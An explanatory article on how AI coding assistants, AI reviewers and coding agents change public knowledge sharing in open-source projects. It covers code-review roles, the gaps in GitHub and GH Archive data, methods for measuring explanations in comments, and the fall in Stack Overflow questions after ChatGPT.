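# How AI Assistance Changes Knowledge Sharing in Open-Source Software: Code Review, Issues and Pull-Request Feedback

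## How open-source projects exchange knowledge in public

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and redistribute. The Linux kernel and the Apache web server are examples, but most open-source projects are small libraries that other programs depend on. A project keeps its code, the code's history and the discussions around it in a repository, usually on a hosting site such as GitHub. Contributors may live on different continents and never meet, so they explain the code to one another in writing that anyone can read. Researchers use the term "knowledge sharing" for public activity through which developers pass on information about code. Since 2021, AI tools have been able to do more and more of the work that used to prompt such explanations. This may have changed how much developers teach each other in public and how good the information they pass on is.

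### One change, from report to merge

In an ordinary but hypothetical case, a user of a small library for reading spreadsheet files finds that it crashes on dates before 1900. The user opens an issue, a public entry where people report a bug, ask a question or propose a feature, and others can comment. A second user confirms the crash and attaches a smaller file that triggers it. A maintainer replies that the file format stores dates as a count of days starting in 1900, so earlier dates arrive as plain text, which the library does not handle. The maintainer adds that a fix would be welcome.

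To propose a change to a project's code, a contributor copies the repository (a "fork"), edits the copy and submits a pull request, which others can inspect, discuss, and accept or reject. According to *How does Software Change?* (2021), the request then appears on a list visible to anyone who can see the project.

The proposed fix returns an empty value for early dates. A reviewer asks why it does not raise an error. The contributor answers that archives mix old and new dates in one file, and an error would stop the whole import. The reviewer accepts that but explains the project's convention that functions never drop data without logging a warning. The reviewer links to the contributing guide and asks for a test. The contributor revises the code, and a maintainer merges the pull request, accepting it into the project's code. Three years later a stranger sees the warning, searches for its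 text, finds the thread and learns in two minutes why the library behaves this way.

Real threads contain the same moves, though seldom all in one thread. Tufano (2026), in *Code Review is a Conversation*, gathers examples from several projects. In an NVIDIA speech-data tool, a reviewer asked where the author used a certain configuration file and whether the scripts would run without it. A reviewer of grpc-gateway, a tool that connects web services, found a change reasonable but could not tell what its test data did, and requested a test. In stylix, a theming project, a reviewer explained the expected local pattern and pointed to the documentation. In LinkedIn's Brooklin project, a reviewer asked for clarification and got it, but no code changed, so the finished code contains no record of the exchange.

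Some large projects review code in public without pull requests. *Why Does Code Review Work for Open Source Software Communities?* (Alami, Cohn and Wasowski, 2019) describes how Linux kernel developers send patches to mailing lists, where other developers criticize them. At least one patch has gone through 20 rounds of review.

### What review is for

In code review, someone other than the author inspects a proposed change, comments on it, asks questions and gives a verdict. Developers most often give catching mistakes as their reason for doing it. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, observed and interviewed 17 developers and testers at Microsoft, sorted 570 review comments by content, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Among the programmers, 44% put finding defects first, and 39% put improving code that already works first,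 for example by making it easier to read.

All but one of the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed brought up learning, although the interviewers didn't ask about it. Code authors pick up conventions or better ways to use a library, and reviewers get to know code that someone else wrote. Bacchelli and Bird call this knowledge transfer. They closely relate it to team awareness, which means that colleagues know what is changing and nobody can alter the software in secret. They also found that developers use review to look for alternative solutions and to make sure that more than one person understands each part of the code.

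Only 8% of the programmers named knowledge transfer as their first reason. Knowledge transfer is largely a by-product of looking for problems, so if a tool finds the problems, that learning could disappear without anyone deciding to give it up.

Code review practices at Microsoft seem close to those in open source, though Microsoft teams have managers and salaries, so their reasons may not carry over. *The Capability of Code Review as a Communication Network* (2025) cites an earlier comparison of review at Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and open-source projects, which found little difference. But open-source maintainers cannot give orders to contributors, so review is the one place where they can exercise power over what contributors do. Maintainers also have a lot to explain in review. Alebachew, Ko and Brown (2025), in *Are We on the Same Page?*, surveyed 102 maintainers and 187 contributors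 and found that maintainers stressed fit with the project's goals, while contributors overestimated the value of novelty.

Pull requests serve purposes other than code review. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) distinguishes five roles, drawing on a software design principle that each concept in a system should serve at most one purpose. By that standard, the pull request is badly overloaded.

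| Role | What the pull request provides | In the spreadsheet example |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | A bundle of edits to test and merge together | The fix and its test enter the code as one unit |
| Review | A place to inspect and discuss the edits | The reviewer questions the empty value |
| Rationale | The reasons for the change and for the verdict on it | The remark about archives stays in the thread |
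| Accountability | The names of the proposer and the approver | Contributor and maintainer both appear on the page |
| External contribution | A way in for people without write access | An outsider fixes the bug |

Most of the knowledge sharing happens through reviewing changes and explaining the reasons for them. It depends on external contribution, since a newcomer who cannot propose a change gets no review to learn from. Some projects have begun to restrict who may open a pull request. A new tool can also take over one of these roles without taking over the others. For example, a developer may be able to inspect a change well in a private conversation with an AI system, but outsiders cannot see any rationale discussed there.

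### Who explains, and why they bother

Core developers maintain a project and decide what to merge, including changes from peripheral developers, who contribute occasionally. Core developers have write access, so they can commit changes to the repository directly, while everyone else has to fork it and ask for their changes to be merged (*Fork Entropy*, 2022). This division is older than GitHub. When a group of frustrated users founded Apache in the mid-1990s, they agreed that many people could suggest changes but only a smaller set could make them, according to Lerner and Tirole (2000) in *The Simple Economics of Open Source*.

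Open-source projects often let more people comment on a contribution than merge it. In Apache Allura, a hosting platform for software projects, any member may review a contribution, but Alami and colleagues report that the maintainer makes the final decision. The burden of explaining a project to outsiders therefore tends to fall on the few people who can approve contributions.

Many open-source contributors are unpaid. Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues (2021) surveyed 242 contributors for *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* and found that 26% received at least some money for open-source work. Most of the 21 contributors whom Alami and colleagues interviewed contributed as part of their jobs, but even the paid reviewers chose what to review by interest, much as volunteers would.

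People contribute to open-source projects partly because they need the software themselves. Somebody who runs a business on a library wants its next version to work. Contributors also want to learn, and 93% of Gerosa and colleagues' respondents agreed that they contribute to improve their skills. A third motive is reputation. To explain why skilled programmers would give their work to a public good, the economists Lerner and Tirole proposed that visible work signals talent to peers and future employers. Reviewers in the projects that Alami and colleagues studied mentioned all three motives, along with care for the project, enjoyment, and a duty to return help.

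*Communal resources in open source software development*, which draws on the file-sharing project Freenet, argues that insiders do so much of the work partly because reputation, learning and control over the technology are worth more to people who are more deeply involved.

It is less certain how much such motives affect what people do. Omidmand and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software*, pooled results from 41 studies of open source and similar collaborations. Motives were more closely associated with the intention to keep contributing than with the work done. Reputation mattered for effort mainly on platforms that display a contributor's standing, and they class GitHub as one of these. Their measures of effort cover many kinds of contribution, from hours worked to lines of edits, whereas a reviewer's decision about whether to write a longer explanation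 is a narrower case.

### A public good with a private cost

Economists call something a public good when nobody can be kept from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. McLure-Wasko and Teigland (2002), in *The Provision of Online Public Goods*, argue that online message threads fit this definition and also have jointness of supply, which means that an answer takes the same effort to write whether one person reads it or thousands do. They studied a discussion network of American lawyers, but the reasoning applies equally to an open repository. It also implies that each participant is better off reading what others write and contributing nothing.

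Let *c* be the effort a reviewer spends writing an explanation, *r* the reviewer's own benefit from it, and *b* the benefit to each of *n* readers. The reviewer has a selfish reason to write it only if *r* > *c*, but it is worth writing for the group whenever *r* + *nb* > *c*. When *n* is large, the second condition is much easier to meet than the first, so many explanations never get written even though their total benefit would be several times the effort. Altruism narrows this gap because an altruistic reviewer counts some of *nb* as a personal gain.

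In *How Open Source software works*, Lakhani and von Hippel (2000) give rough figures from a public help forum for Apache users. A reply typically took one to five minutes to write, and people who received answers estimated that they had saved 381 minutes on average. Their estimates may well be inflated, but even a tenth of that figure would far exceed the time spent replying, and it doesn't include the time saved by later readers. Helpers spent more time reading through the forum to find questions they could answer, but they did that reading anyway, mainly to learn. The forum therefore depended on a private benefit to helpers, and a quicker way to learn could have weakened it.

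A few people also did much of the answering. Between 1996 and 1999, the 100 most active helpers, 2% of the total, wrote about half the answers. Among the lawyers, 23 of 526 participants wrote about half the responses. A public record of this kind can shrink because a few dozen people change their habits, regardless of what the thousands of others do.

### Four kinds of AI assistance

According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), bots were already labeling, testing and reviewing pull requests before AI agents began to write them. Many were rule-based bots, which are automated accounts that perform tasks such as updating dependencies by following fixed rules, without a language model. Tools built on language models came in four kinds.

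In June 2021, GitHub released a preview of Copilot, a code completion tool that suggested the next lines as a developer typed. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, let developers describe a problem in ordinary language and get an explanation in a private conversation. Completion tools and chatbots are both coding assistants, meaning that they suggest or explain code to a person who remains the author.

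AI reviewers post their own comments on pull requests. Some were in use earlier, but they reached large scale in 2025, when GitHub's own reviewer left preview. Coding agents, which carry out whole programming tasks and can also open the pull requests, became widespread the same year. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) says agent-written pull requests became an active concern in 2025 and 2026. By June 2026, agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month, according to GitHub figures cited by Treude and Baltes.

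These tools could have affected the spreadsheet example at different points. Code completion might have helped the contributor write the fix sooner, and perhaps write two more that week, which would have given reviewers more work. A chatbot might have given the first user a workaround for the crash, and then nobody would have opened the issue. An AI reviewer could have requested the test before any maintainer looked at the code. If a coding agent had written the fix, the reviewer's comment about silent data loss would have gone to the agent and the person running it, who might not have read it.

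For that reason, a finding about code completion in 2022 does not automatically hold for chatbots, and is even less likely to hold for agents in 2026. Product names can obscure these differences. "Copilot" was first the name of a completion tool and later also of a chatbot, a reviewer and an agent, so the dates of a study's data are often a better guide to what it examined than the tool name in its title.

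### Amount, content and openness

Whether AI assistance is good or bad for knowledge sharing is really three questions, and the answers need not agree.

One question is whether developers give each other more or less feedback. Researchers usually count reviews, issues and comments, but the answer can depend on whether they compare totals or feedback per change. If completion tools double the number of pull requests and reviewers write 50% more comments, the project has more feedback in total, but contributors get less on each change, on average.

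Comment counts also don't reflect content. "Looks good" and a paragraph on how a file format stores dates each count as one comment. An AI reviewer could multiply the number of comments on a project without adding anything a newcomer would want to read, or it could handle the formatting complaints and free the humans to discuss design. Length is also a poor measure of a comment's value, since a single sentence naming the right convention may be more useful than a page.

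The last is whether the exchange stays public, a choice developers faced long before chatbots. In a sample of 1,288 questions from the Apache forum, Lakhani and von Hippel found that 16% drew only a private reply by email. Most askers who received both public and private replies judged them equally valuable, so askers lost little when the reply was private, but later readers with the same problem found the question unanswered. A decline in public comments may therefore mean that developers are explaining less, or that they are explaining as much as ever in private.

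## Measuring knowledge sharing from repository data

Studies of AI and knowledge sharing in open source mostly use GitHub's public, downloadable records of user activity, which go back more than a decade. These records have no field for "explanation", so researchers must choose something countable to stand in for it. That choice can determine whether the same events look like a rise or a fall in knowledge sharing.

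### What GitHub makes public

GitHub's application programming interface (API) lets programs retrieve the information that visitors see on the site. For a pull request, this includes the description, the edits, the dates it was opened and merged, and each comment with its author and time. Comments can be general comments in the conversation below the pull request, inline comments on particular lines of code, or formal reviews, which have a verdict and often a written summary.

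A program has to request a pull request's inline comments and general comments separately. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, fetched inline comments from an address for pull requests and general comments from an address for issues. General comments are found under issues because the API treats every pull request as an issue, according to GitHub's *Issue event types*. A researcher who downloads a project's "issues" without removing the pull requests could mistake an increase in AI-written code for an increase in bug reports.

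The API also cuts off long lists. A search returns at most 1,000 results, and the list of commits (saved sets of edits) in a pull request ends at 250. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), which covers two large projects for running language models, got around the search limit by splitting busy months in half. *PQC-Corpus* (2026), a dataset on projects that use quantum-resistant cryptography, recovered missing commits from copies of the repositories. Only 23 pull requests needed this, but their commits beyond the limit made up 28.5% of the dataset's links between pull requests and commits. Cutoffs remove the most data from the busiest projects. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) checked for missing data by comparing the number of pull requests collected from each repository with GitHub's own search count, and reports a shortfall of 0.30%.

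The other main source is GH Archive, an independent project that has saved GitHub's public events, such as opening an issue or posting a comment, in hourly files since February 2011. Researchers can use it to look across public repositories without choosing them in advance, and to see activity that has since disappeared from the site. For example, when Agarwal and colleagues used the API to get the full histories of 3,000 repositories, they could not find 140 because the owners had deleted or renamed them or made them private.

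GH Archive contains little information about the people behind the accounts. *Interact and React* (2025), a study of gender patterns in one project, took usernames from the archive and requested each user's public profile through the API, which gave a display name, location, email address and short biography. Users write these entries themselves and can leave them blank.

Neither source is a full account of how a project works. *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the recorded metadata omits or misrepresents much of the activity on GitHub.

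### A break in the event log

GH Archive gets its data from GitHub's Events API, which GitHub has cut back twice. In January 2025, GitHub shortened the available history from 90 days to 30, as its *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API* (2024) had announced. On October 7, 2025, it removed many pull-request details, commit summaries, and a field showing a commenter's relationship to the project, which had been an easy way to tell core developers from peripheral ones. The same update added events for GitHub Discussions, a repository's forum.

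GitHub (2025) said that removing these fields meant "no loss of data", since they were still available through the main API. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) disagree in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*. They traced 6.15 million contributors through GH Archive but had to stop at September 2025, because they found no public source showing who wrote later commits. The difference is probably due to scale, since someone studying 300 projects can request the missing details item by item, which is much harder for someone studying all of GitHub.

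The archive has also lost most of its coverage. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) found that in August 2026 it held roughly 2% of the issue volume they got by crawling the API, and that its events had lacked pull-request descriptions since October 9, 2025. One possible cause of the low volume is that the Events API shows no more than 300 events at a time, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for events*, so a collector that polls too infrequently misses the rest.

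A chart of monthly issues drawn from GH Archive would therefore appear to show public discussion collapsing at some point before August 2026, just as coding agents were spreading, when it was the archive's coverage that had collapsed. Studies of ChatGPT in 2023 use data from before these changes, but researchers cannot extend them to 2026 by running the same query on later months. Programs that use the main API may need changes too, because GitHub's *REST API version 2026-03-10 is now available* (2026) announced the first dated version to break compatibility with earlier ones.

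### Counts and rates

The simplest measure is a count of activity. For example, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) uses the number of reviews, newly opened issues and discussions as a proxy for knowledge sharing. Counts are easy to collect, work in any language and can cover whole countries, but they leave out the content of the contributions.

They also depend on which comments a researcher collects. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* leaves out replies within a thread, review summaries and general comments. When developers ask Copilot's coding agent for something, they mostly do so in comments that mention it by name, which they do far less often with other agents. A count of inline comments could therefore understate the feedback on Copilot's pull requests. Treude and Baltes point out that reviews held in a private conversation with an agent leave no comments.

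Dividing the number of comments by the number of pull requests shows how much feedback a typical contribution gets. Because changes vary in size, Agarwal and colleagues also report comments per thousand lines changed. This rate adjusts for size, but it can fall even when reviewers write as many comments as before. Suppose a reviewer writes four comments on a 200-line change, a rate of 20 per thousand lines. If an AI tool makes the same change 400 lines long and the reviewer still writes four comments, the rate is 10. Whether the contributor has lost anything depends on what is in the extra lines. Repetitive test code may need no explanation, but 200 lines of new logic probably need some.

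Researchers who average over many projects must also choose whether to give equal weight to each pull request or to each project. Suppose one project has 1,000 pull requests with one comment each, and nine others have 10 pull requests each, with five comments on each pull request. Pooling all the pull requests gives 1.3 comments per pull request, while averaging the ten projects' own rates gives 4.6. The first figure describes the typical pull request and the second describes the typical project, so researchers should state which they are measuring. Agarwal and colleagues mostly average across projects to keep the largest ones from dominating.

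Definitions can even reverse a result. In their data, whether agents' pull requests get more or less independent review than people's depends on whether one treats the agent as the author or as a tool. The developer who started the agent is an independent reviewer in the first case, but is checking their own work in the second. Both readings of the same data are defensible.

### Labeling what comments contain

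To find out whether comments teach anything, a person or a machine has to read them. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) sorted 278,790 inline conversations from 300 projects into nine categories taken from Bacchelli and Bird's study of review at Microsoft.

| Category | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Code improvement | Suggests clearer or better-organized code where nothing is broken |
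| Defect detection | Points out an error in how the code works |
| External impact | Warns of consequences elsewhere in the system |
| Knowledge transfer | Explains a concept, convention or practice, or points to a resource |
| Testing | Asks for new tests or corrections to tests |
| Understanding | Asks about context, reasons or intent |
| Social | Thanks or encourages someone |
| No feedback | Offers nothing of technical substance |
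| Miscellaneous | Writes something that fits no other category |

They gave the definitions to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, along with one comment at a time. The model returned a single category and a confidence score from 1 to 10. They dropped about 10,000 conversations (3.6% of the total) with scores below 8. The first author then labeled 383 comments by hand, and they compared these labels with the model's.

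The plain percentage of matching labels is a poor test, since two labelers will often agree by luck when one category is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of comments the labelers agree on, and *p*ₑ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

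Suppose a person and a model each mark 5 of 100 comments as knowledge transfer, but only two comments are marked by both. They agree on those two and on the 92 that neither marked, so *p*ₒ is 0.94, which seems excellent. By chance they would agree on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905 of the comments. Kappa is then only 0.035 / 0.095, or 0.37, because they mostly disagree about which comments transfer knowledge.

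Zhong and colleagues got a kappa of 0.85, which by the usual convention is almost perfect agreement. That is good evidence for their labels as a whole, but much weaker evidence for the knowledge-transfer label, which matters most here. People started 44% of the conversations and opened about one in twenty of those with knowledge transfer, while AI reviewers almost never opened with it. A random sample of 383 would therefore contain only about eight such comments, and the model could mislabel half of them without kappa falling much. In a better check, two people would independently label a sample of a few hundred comments that the model called knowledge transfer and a few hundred that it did not.

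Their procedure also labels only the first comment in each conversation, because replies depend on what came before. In the spreadsheet example, the reviewer first asked why the function returned an empty value, and explained the project's rule about warnings only after the contributor had answered. If these comments were in one inline thread, the procedure would label the thread as understanding and miss the explanation. It would also miss the contributor's remark about archives, which may be the most useful sentence for someone reading the thread years later. These counts therefore probably understate how much people teach each other in review. They are more useful for comparing groups, as long as explanations appear in replies about equally often in each group.

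Some researchers compute properties of the text instead of sorting comments into categories. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed coding agents' pull requests. The average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the later half. Yu and colleagues expected the comments to become less informative too, and tested this with four measures. Two measured how varied the words were. A third counted references to code, such as file names and line numbers, relative to the comment's length. The fourth recorded whether a comment contained a question mark, a block of code or a verb such as "rename". None of these measures declined significantly.

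The comments may have been as good as before, but the measures are crude: "Typo?" passes the last test, while a careful paragraph on why a project avoids a certain library might fail it. Yu and colleagues also converted each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found that reviewers' later comments differed from their early ones by more than chance would explain. This method can show that comments changed, but not whether they got better or worse.

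### Whether a comment changed the code

A fourth kind of measure tracks whether anybody acted on the feedback. Zhong and colleagues count a conversation as leading to a code change if a later edit addresses at least one of its comments and is still there when the project merges the pull request. For example, if a reviewer asks for a check that a value exists and the author adds it, the conversation counts unless the author removes the check before the merge or the project rejects the pull request.

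Deciding whether an edit "addresses" a comment is the hard part. When a reviewer writes out replacement code, Zhong and colleagues compare the author's new code with both the suggestion and the original. They measure similarity by dividing the number of terms that two pieces of code share by the number of terms in the longer piece, and they count the suggestion as addressed if the new code is closer to it than to the original. When a comment is only in words, they use a language model to classify whether the edit addresses it. Zhong and colleagues checked 50 of these classifications by hand and agreed with all of them, though a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of several percent.

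Sun and colleagues use a language model to judge first whether a comment is valid, meaning that it raises something an author could act on, and then whether the author addressed it. The first step matters because some AI reviewers post a comment even when they find nothing wrong. Without it, developers would appear to be ignoring a tool that often writes "no problems here".

Uptake measures are good at detecting noise, because authors seldom change code in response to comments they find useless, but they are much worse at detecting learning. The clarification in the Brooklin exchange scores zero because no code changed. A comment that persuades a contributor to leave the code alone also scores zero, as does an explanation for rejecting a newcomer's pull request that makes the next one better. Yet a correction to a variable name counts in full. An uptake rate is therefore best read as a measure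 of how useful comments are to the change at hand.

### An invented example

Suppose a hypothetical group of projects receives 100 pull requests before adopting AI tools, with an average of four human comments on each, and 5% of those comments transfer knowledge. After adoption, it receives 160 pull requests, with an average of 2.5 human comments and three bot comments on each, and 4% of the human comments transfer knowledge.

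| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 160 | +60% |
| All comments | 400 | 880 | +120% |
| Human comments | 400 | 400 | none |
| Human comments per pull request | 4 | 2.5 | −37.5% |
| Human knowledge-transfer comments | 20 | 16 | −20% |
| The same, per 100 pull requests | 20 | 10 | −50% |

A researcher could accurately report from these figures that discussion more than doubled, that human discussion held steady, or that contributors get half as much teaching per pull request. The last row matters most to a newcomer hoping to learn from a review, while the total of 20 or 16 matters more to someone searching old threads.

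The table assumes that none of the bots' 480 comments explain anything. If 1% contained a real explanation, the total would rise by about five to 21, slightly above the original 20. Whether the count rises or falls can therefore depend on a small share of machine-written comments and on whether they count as developers sharing knowledge. The numbers are also so small that a fall from 20 to 16 could easily be chance. A study would need hundreds of labeled explanations to detect a 20% decline with any confidence.

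### Separating AI's effect from everything else

Even a perfect measure of knowledge sharing cannot show why it changed. Developers comment less in August and more when a project nears a release, and programming languages gain and lose popularity. Difference-in-differences is a method for removing such influences by comparing the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one.

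Suppose Italian developers lose access to an AI tool that French developers keep. Italians go from 10 public actions a week to 9, and the French go from 10 to 10.5. Looking at Italy alone suggests a fall of 10%. But if Italians would otherwise have followed the French, they would have reached 10.5, so the ratio that isolates the loss of access is

(9 / 10) / (10.5 / 10) = 0.9 / 1.05 = 0.857

which is a fall of about 14%. A multiplier on a count like this is an incidence rate ratio. Studies usually estimate it from thousands of developers at once, with a model such as

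log(expected actions of developer *i* in week *t*) = *a*ᵢ + *g*ₜ + *β* × *D*ᵢₜ

*a*ᵢ accounts for how active each developer normally is, *g*ₜ accounts for whatever affects everyone in a given week, and *D*ᵢₜ is 1 for Italians during the loss of access and 0 otherwise. The incidence rate ratio is *e* raised to the power *β*, which is about −0.154 in the example. Economists call this a two-way fixed effects model.

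If such a model finds that losing a tool multiplies activity by 0.857, a drop of about 14%, activity must then rise by nearly 17% (a factor of 1.167) to return to its earlier level. A 14% loss is therefore not evidence of a 14% gain from having the tool.

The calculation depends on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed alike had there been no ban. No data can confirm this, since nobody can observe Italy without the ban over the same period. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in the preceding months. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but it could still fail if, for example, a public holiday fell only in Italy during the ban. "Alike" is also ambiguous when the groups start at different levels. If the French go from 20 actions to 22 and the Italians from 10 to 11, both have grown by 10%, but the French have added twice as many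 actions. Comparing ratios would show no effect, whereas comparing differences would show that the ban reduced Italian activity by one action.

The comparison group must also be unaffected, which is hard to guarantee in open source because Italian and French contributors work in the same repositories. If Italian reviewers comment less, French contributors have fewer comments to answer, so their activity falls too and the estimated effect is too small.

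Projects adopt most AI tools at different times, and this staggered adoption can also distort estimates of a tool's effect. Suppose an AI tool raises human comments by one a week in a project's first month of use and by three a week in its second. Project A adopts it in January and Project B in February. From January to February, A's weekly comments rise by two because the effect is still growing, and B's rise by one. A model that uses A as the comparison for B would estimate that the tool reduced B's comments by one a week, even though it increased comments in both projects. Newer methods avoid this problem by comparing each adopter only with projects that have not adopted the tool yet, but few such projects remain once a tool is popular.

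Developers also choose whether to use AI, and Bonabi and colleagues argue that this choice may go along with skill, motivation or the demands of a project, any of which could affect knowledge sharing directly. For example, a project might install an AI reviewer because its maintainers are exhausted. If they then comment less, researchers could blame the tool for a decline that would have happened anyway. Bonabi and colleagues prefer to study a sudden loss of access because it affects everyone in a country at once, whether or not they were keen on the tool. This is a strong argument, but it limits researchers to the few occasions when a government or company cuts off access. Such studies also measure the effect of losing a familiar tool, which may differ from the effect of getting it.

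### Who wrote the comment, and where

GitHub marks each account as a user or a bot, but it doesn't record whether a bot uses AI. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* removes accounts marked as bots, then those with "bot" in their names. This is enough for counting people, but it removes AI reviewers along with programs that only report test results. To separate them, Zhong and colleagues looked up every bot account by hand and found 16 AI reviewers. Sun and colleagues couldn't rely on account names, because the AI reviewers they studied post from an account that other automated tasks also use. They had to search projects' configuration files to see which tool was running.

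Coding agents are harder to spot because many work through a developer's own account. Agarwal and colleagues look for traces of agents in account names, the first commit and the names of branches (separate lines of work in a repository). They class every remaining pull request as human unless GitHub marks the account as a bot, so they can mistake an agent that leaves no trace for a person. Yu and colleagues used AIDev, a dataset that attributes pull requests to agents with 94% precision, meaning that 94% of those attributions are correct. This figure doesn't measure how many agents' pull requests the dataset misses.

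A related error, which has no technical fix so far, arises when reviewers paste a chatbot's answer under their own names. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they count such comments as human, even where the reviewer says that AI helped. This may distort trends more than single snapshots. If pasting became more common between 2023 and 2026, human comments would seem to grow longer and more explanatory, and a labeling model would record more knowledge transfer by people. Readers might still learn from the pasted text, but it is weak evidence that developers are putting more effort into teaching.

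Errors about where developers live mostly make effects look smaller. Studies that compare countries usually rely on the location in developers' profiles, which may be outdated, a joke or blank. Suppose a tenth of the "Italians" in the earlier example live abroad, keep their access and behave like the French. The group's average then falls to 9.15 instead of 9, and the estimated loss shrinks from 14% to 13%. That error is tolerable, but a harder problem is that developers who fill in their profiles may be more sociable or more eager for work than those who don't, so the result may not hold for everyone else.

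Bonabi and colleagues study only public repositories, as anyone outside GitHub must. This limit is mostly right for studying public knowledge, because strangers can't learn from private repositories. It is misleading when a study treats public activity as a sign of how much developers help each other in general, because a team that moves its work to a private repository appears to have stopped working.

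Opening an issue is the most ambiguous action. A precise bug report tells maintainers something they did not know, and their reply may help many later readers. But many issues are requests for help from people who have not found the answer in the documentation. If both count as knowledge sharing, measured sharing falls when a chatbot starts answering the easy questions, even if maintainers write as many explanations as before. Counting replies separately from new issues would help, as would labeling issues as reports or questions, but neither would show whether people who stopped asking found good answers elsewhere.

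## Private answers from chatbots in place of public questions

People who stop asking questions in public may be asking a chatbot instead. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Its summary, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), reports that 70% ask AI when they need an answer and 64% visit the site less often for simple questions. Developers may benefit from getting a chatbot's reply in seconds, but other people may lose the public answer they would have read.

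### How a private answer could remove a public one

Suppose the user in the spreadsheet example asks a chatbot about the crash instead of opening an issue, and the chatbot suggests removing the early dates before importing the file. The workaround means the user no longer needs to report the crash, so no maintainer explains the date format and nobody fixes the library. The next person with the same crash searches for the error message and finds nothing. The public text used to train later language models won't include a thread about it either.

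The argument that private chatbot answers keep useful discussions out of the public record depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that the user would otherwise have asked in public. If they would have given up instead, the public record loses nothing. The second is that the public thread would have added something new, since repeating a question that has already been answered helps few readers.

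The claim about later models is only partly right. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) point out in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* that the company running a chatbot owns the data from its conversations. That company may be able to learn from the data, but competitors and human readers cannot. Because public answers are a public good, the person choosing where to ask bears almost none of this loss.

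### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted weekly questions and answers on Stack Overflow from January 2022 to May 2023. They compared these counts with those from four sites where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. They chose the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China. They chose Mathematics and MathOverflow, which cover university and research mathematics, because the free version of ChatGPT handled mathematics badly at the time.

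Using a difference-in-differences analysis, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimate that posting fell by an average of 15% relative to the comparison sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The gap widened as more people adopted ChatGPT, reaching about 25% by the end of April 2023. They consider 25% a lower bound because some Russian and Chinese users got around the restrictions and the comparison sites probably lost some posts too.

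Questions alone fell by an estimated 10%, but this figure is less certain. Given the standard error, the change could be anything from a fall of about 20% to a rise of 1%. If total posts fell by more than questions did, answers must have fallen by even more, and answers contain most of the explanation. Experienced users cut back more on answering than on asking. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that a shrinking audience had made answers less rewarding to write, in which case the decline would lead to further decline.

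Their design has only one affected site, so the estimated effect of ChatGPT would include the effects of anything else that happened to Stack Overflow that winter. For example, the site effectively banned AI-written posts within a week of ChatGPT's release, which could have reduced posting even if nobody moved their questions to a chatbot.

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also found a decline when they compared questions on Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics from October 2022 to mid-March 2023 with those from the same months a year earlier. According to a column in Communications of the ACM about this research, weekly questions fell by more than 10% per topic. Burtch and colleagues also estimated that visits to the site fell by 12%, or about a million people a day, compared with a forecast based on traffic to other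 popular websites.

Later counts leave no doubt that people ask far fewer questions there. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives yearly totals from the site's public database:

| Year | New questions | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,000 | |
| 2023 | 789,000 | −41% |
| 2024 | 399,000 | −49% |
| 2025 | 109,000 | −73% |

According to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), users asked 969 questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, compared with about 109,000 in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. In the first seven months of 2026, they asked about 12,000. The database omits deleted questions, and older questions have had longer to be deleted, so the true decline is probably slightly steeper.

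AI did not necessarily cause all of the decline. Monthly questions peaked at about 207,000 in March 2014 and had almost halved before ChatGPT existed. Many users blame moderators who closed questions quickly and treated beginners harshly. The later years also lack a good comparison group. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose not to extend their model past May 2023 because strong language models had become available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics. Still, the timing is consistent with AI having contributed. Questions fell most steeply from 2023 to 2025, and Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers using AI tools rose from 44% to 79% over the same period.

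Stack Overflow disputes that its knowledge is disappearing. In a statement in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), its head of community argues that developers now get the same knowledge through other tools and report asking more advanced questions. This argument is reasonable for the existing archive of roughly 24 million questions, but much weaker for a library released in 2026, because hardly anyone is adding questions about it.

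### Which questions disappeared

A site can lose many of its questions without losing much knowledge. Suppose it gets 100 questions a week, 80 that repeat old ones and 20 that are new. If people take 60 of the repeats and two of the new questions to chatbots instead, the site loses 62% of its questions but only 10% of its new ones.

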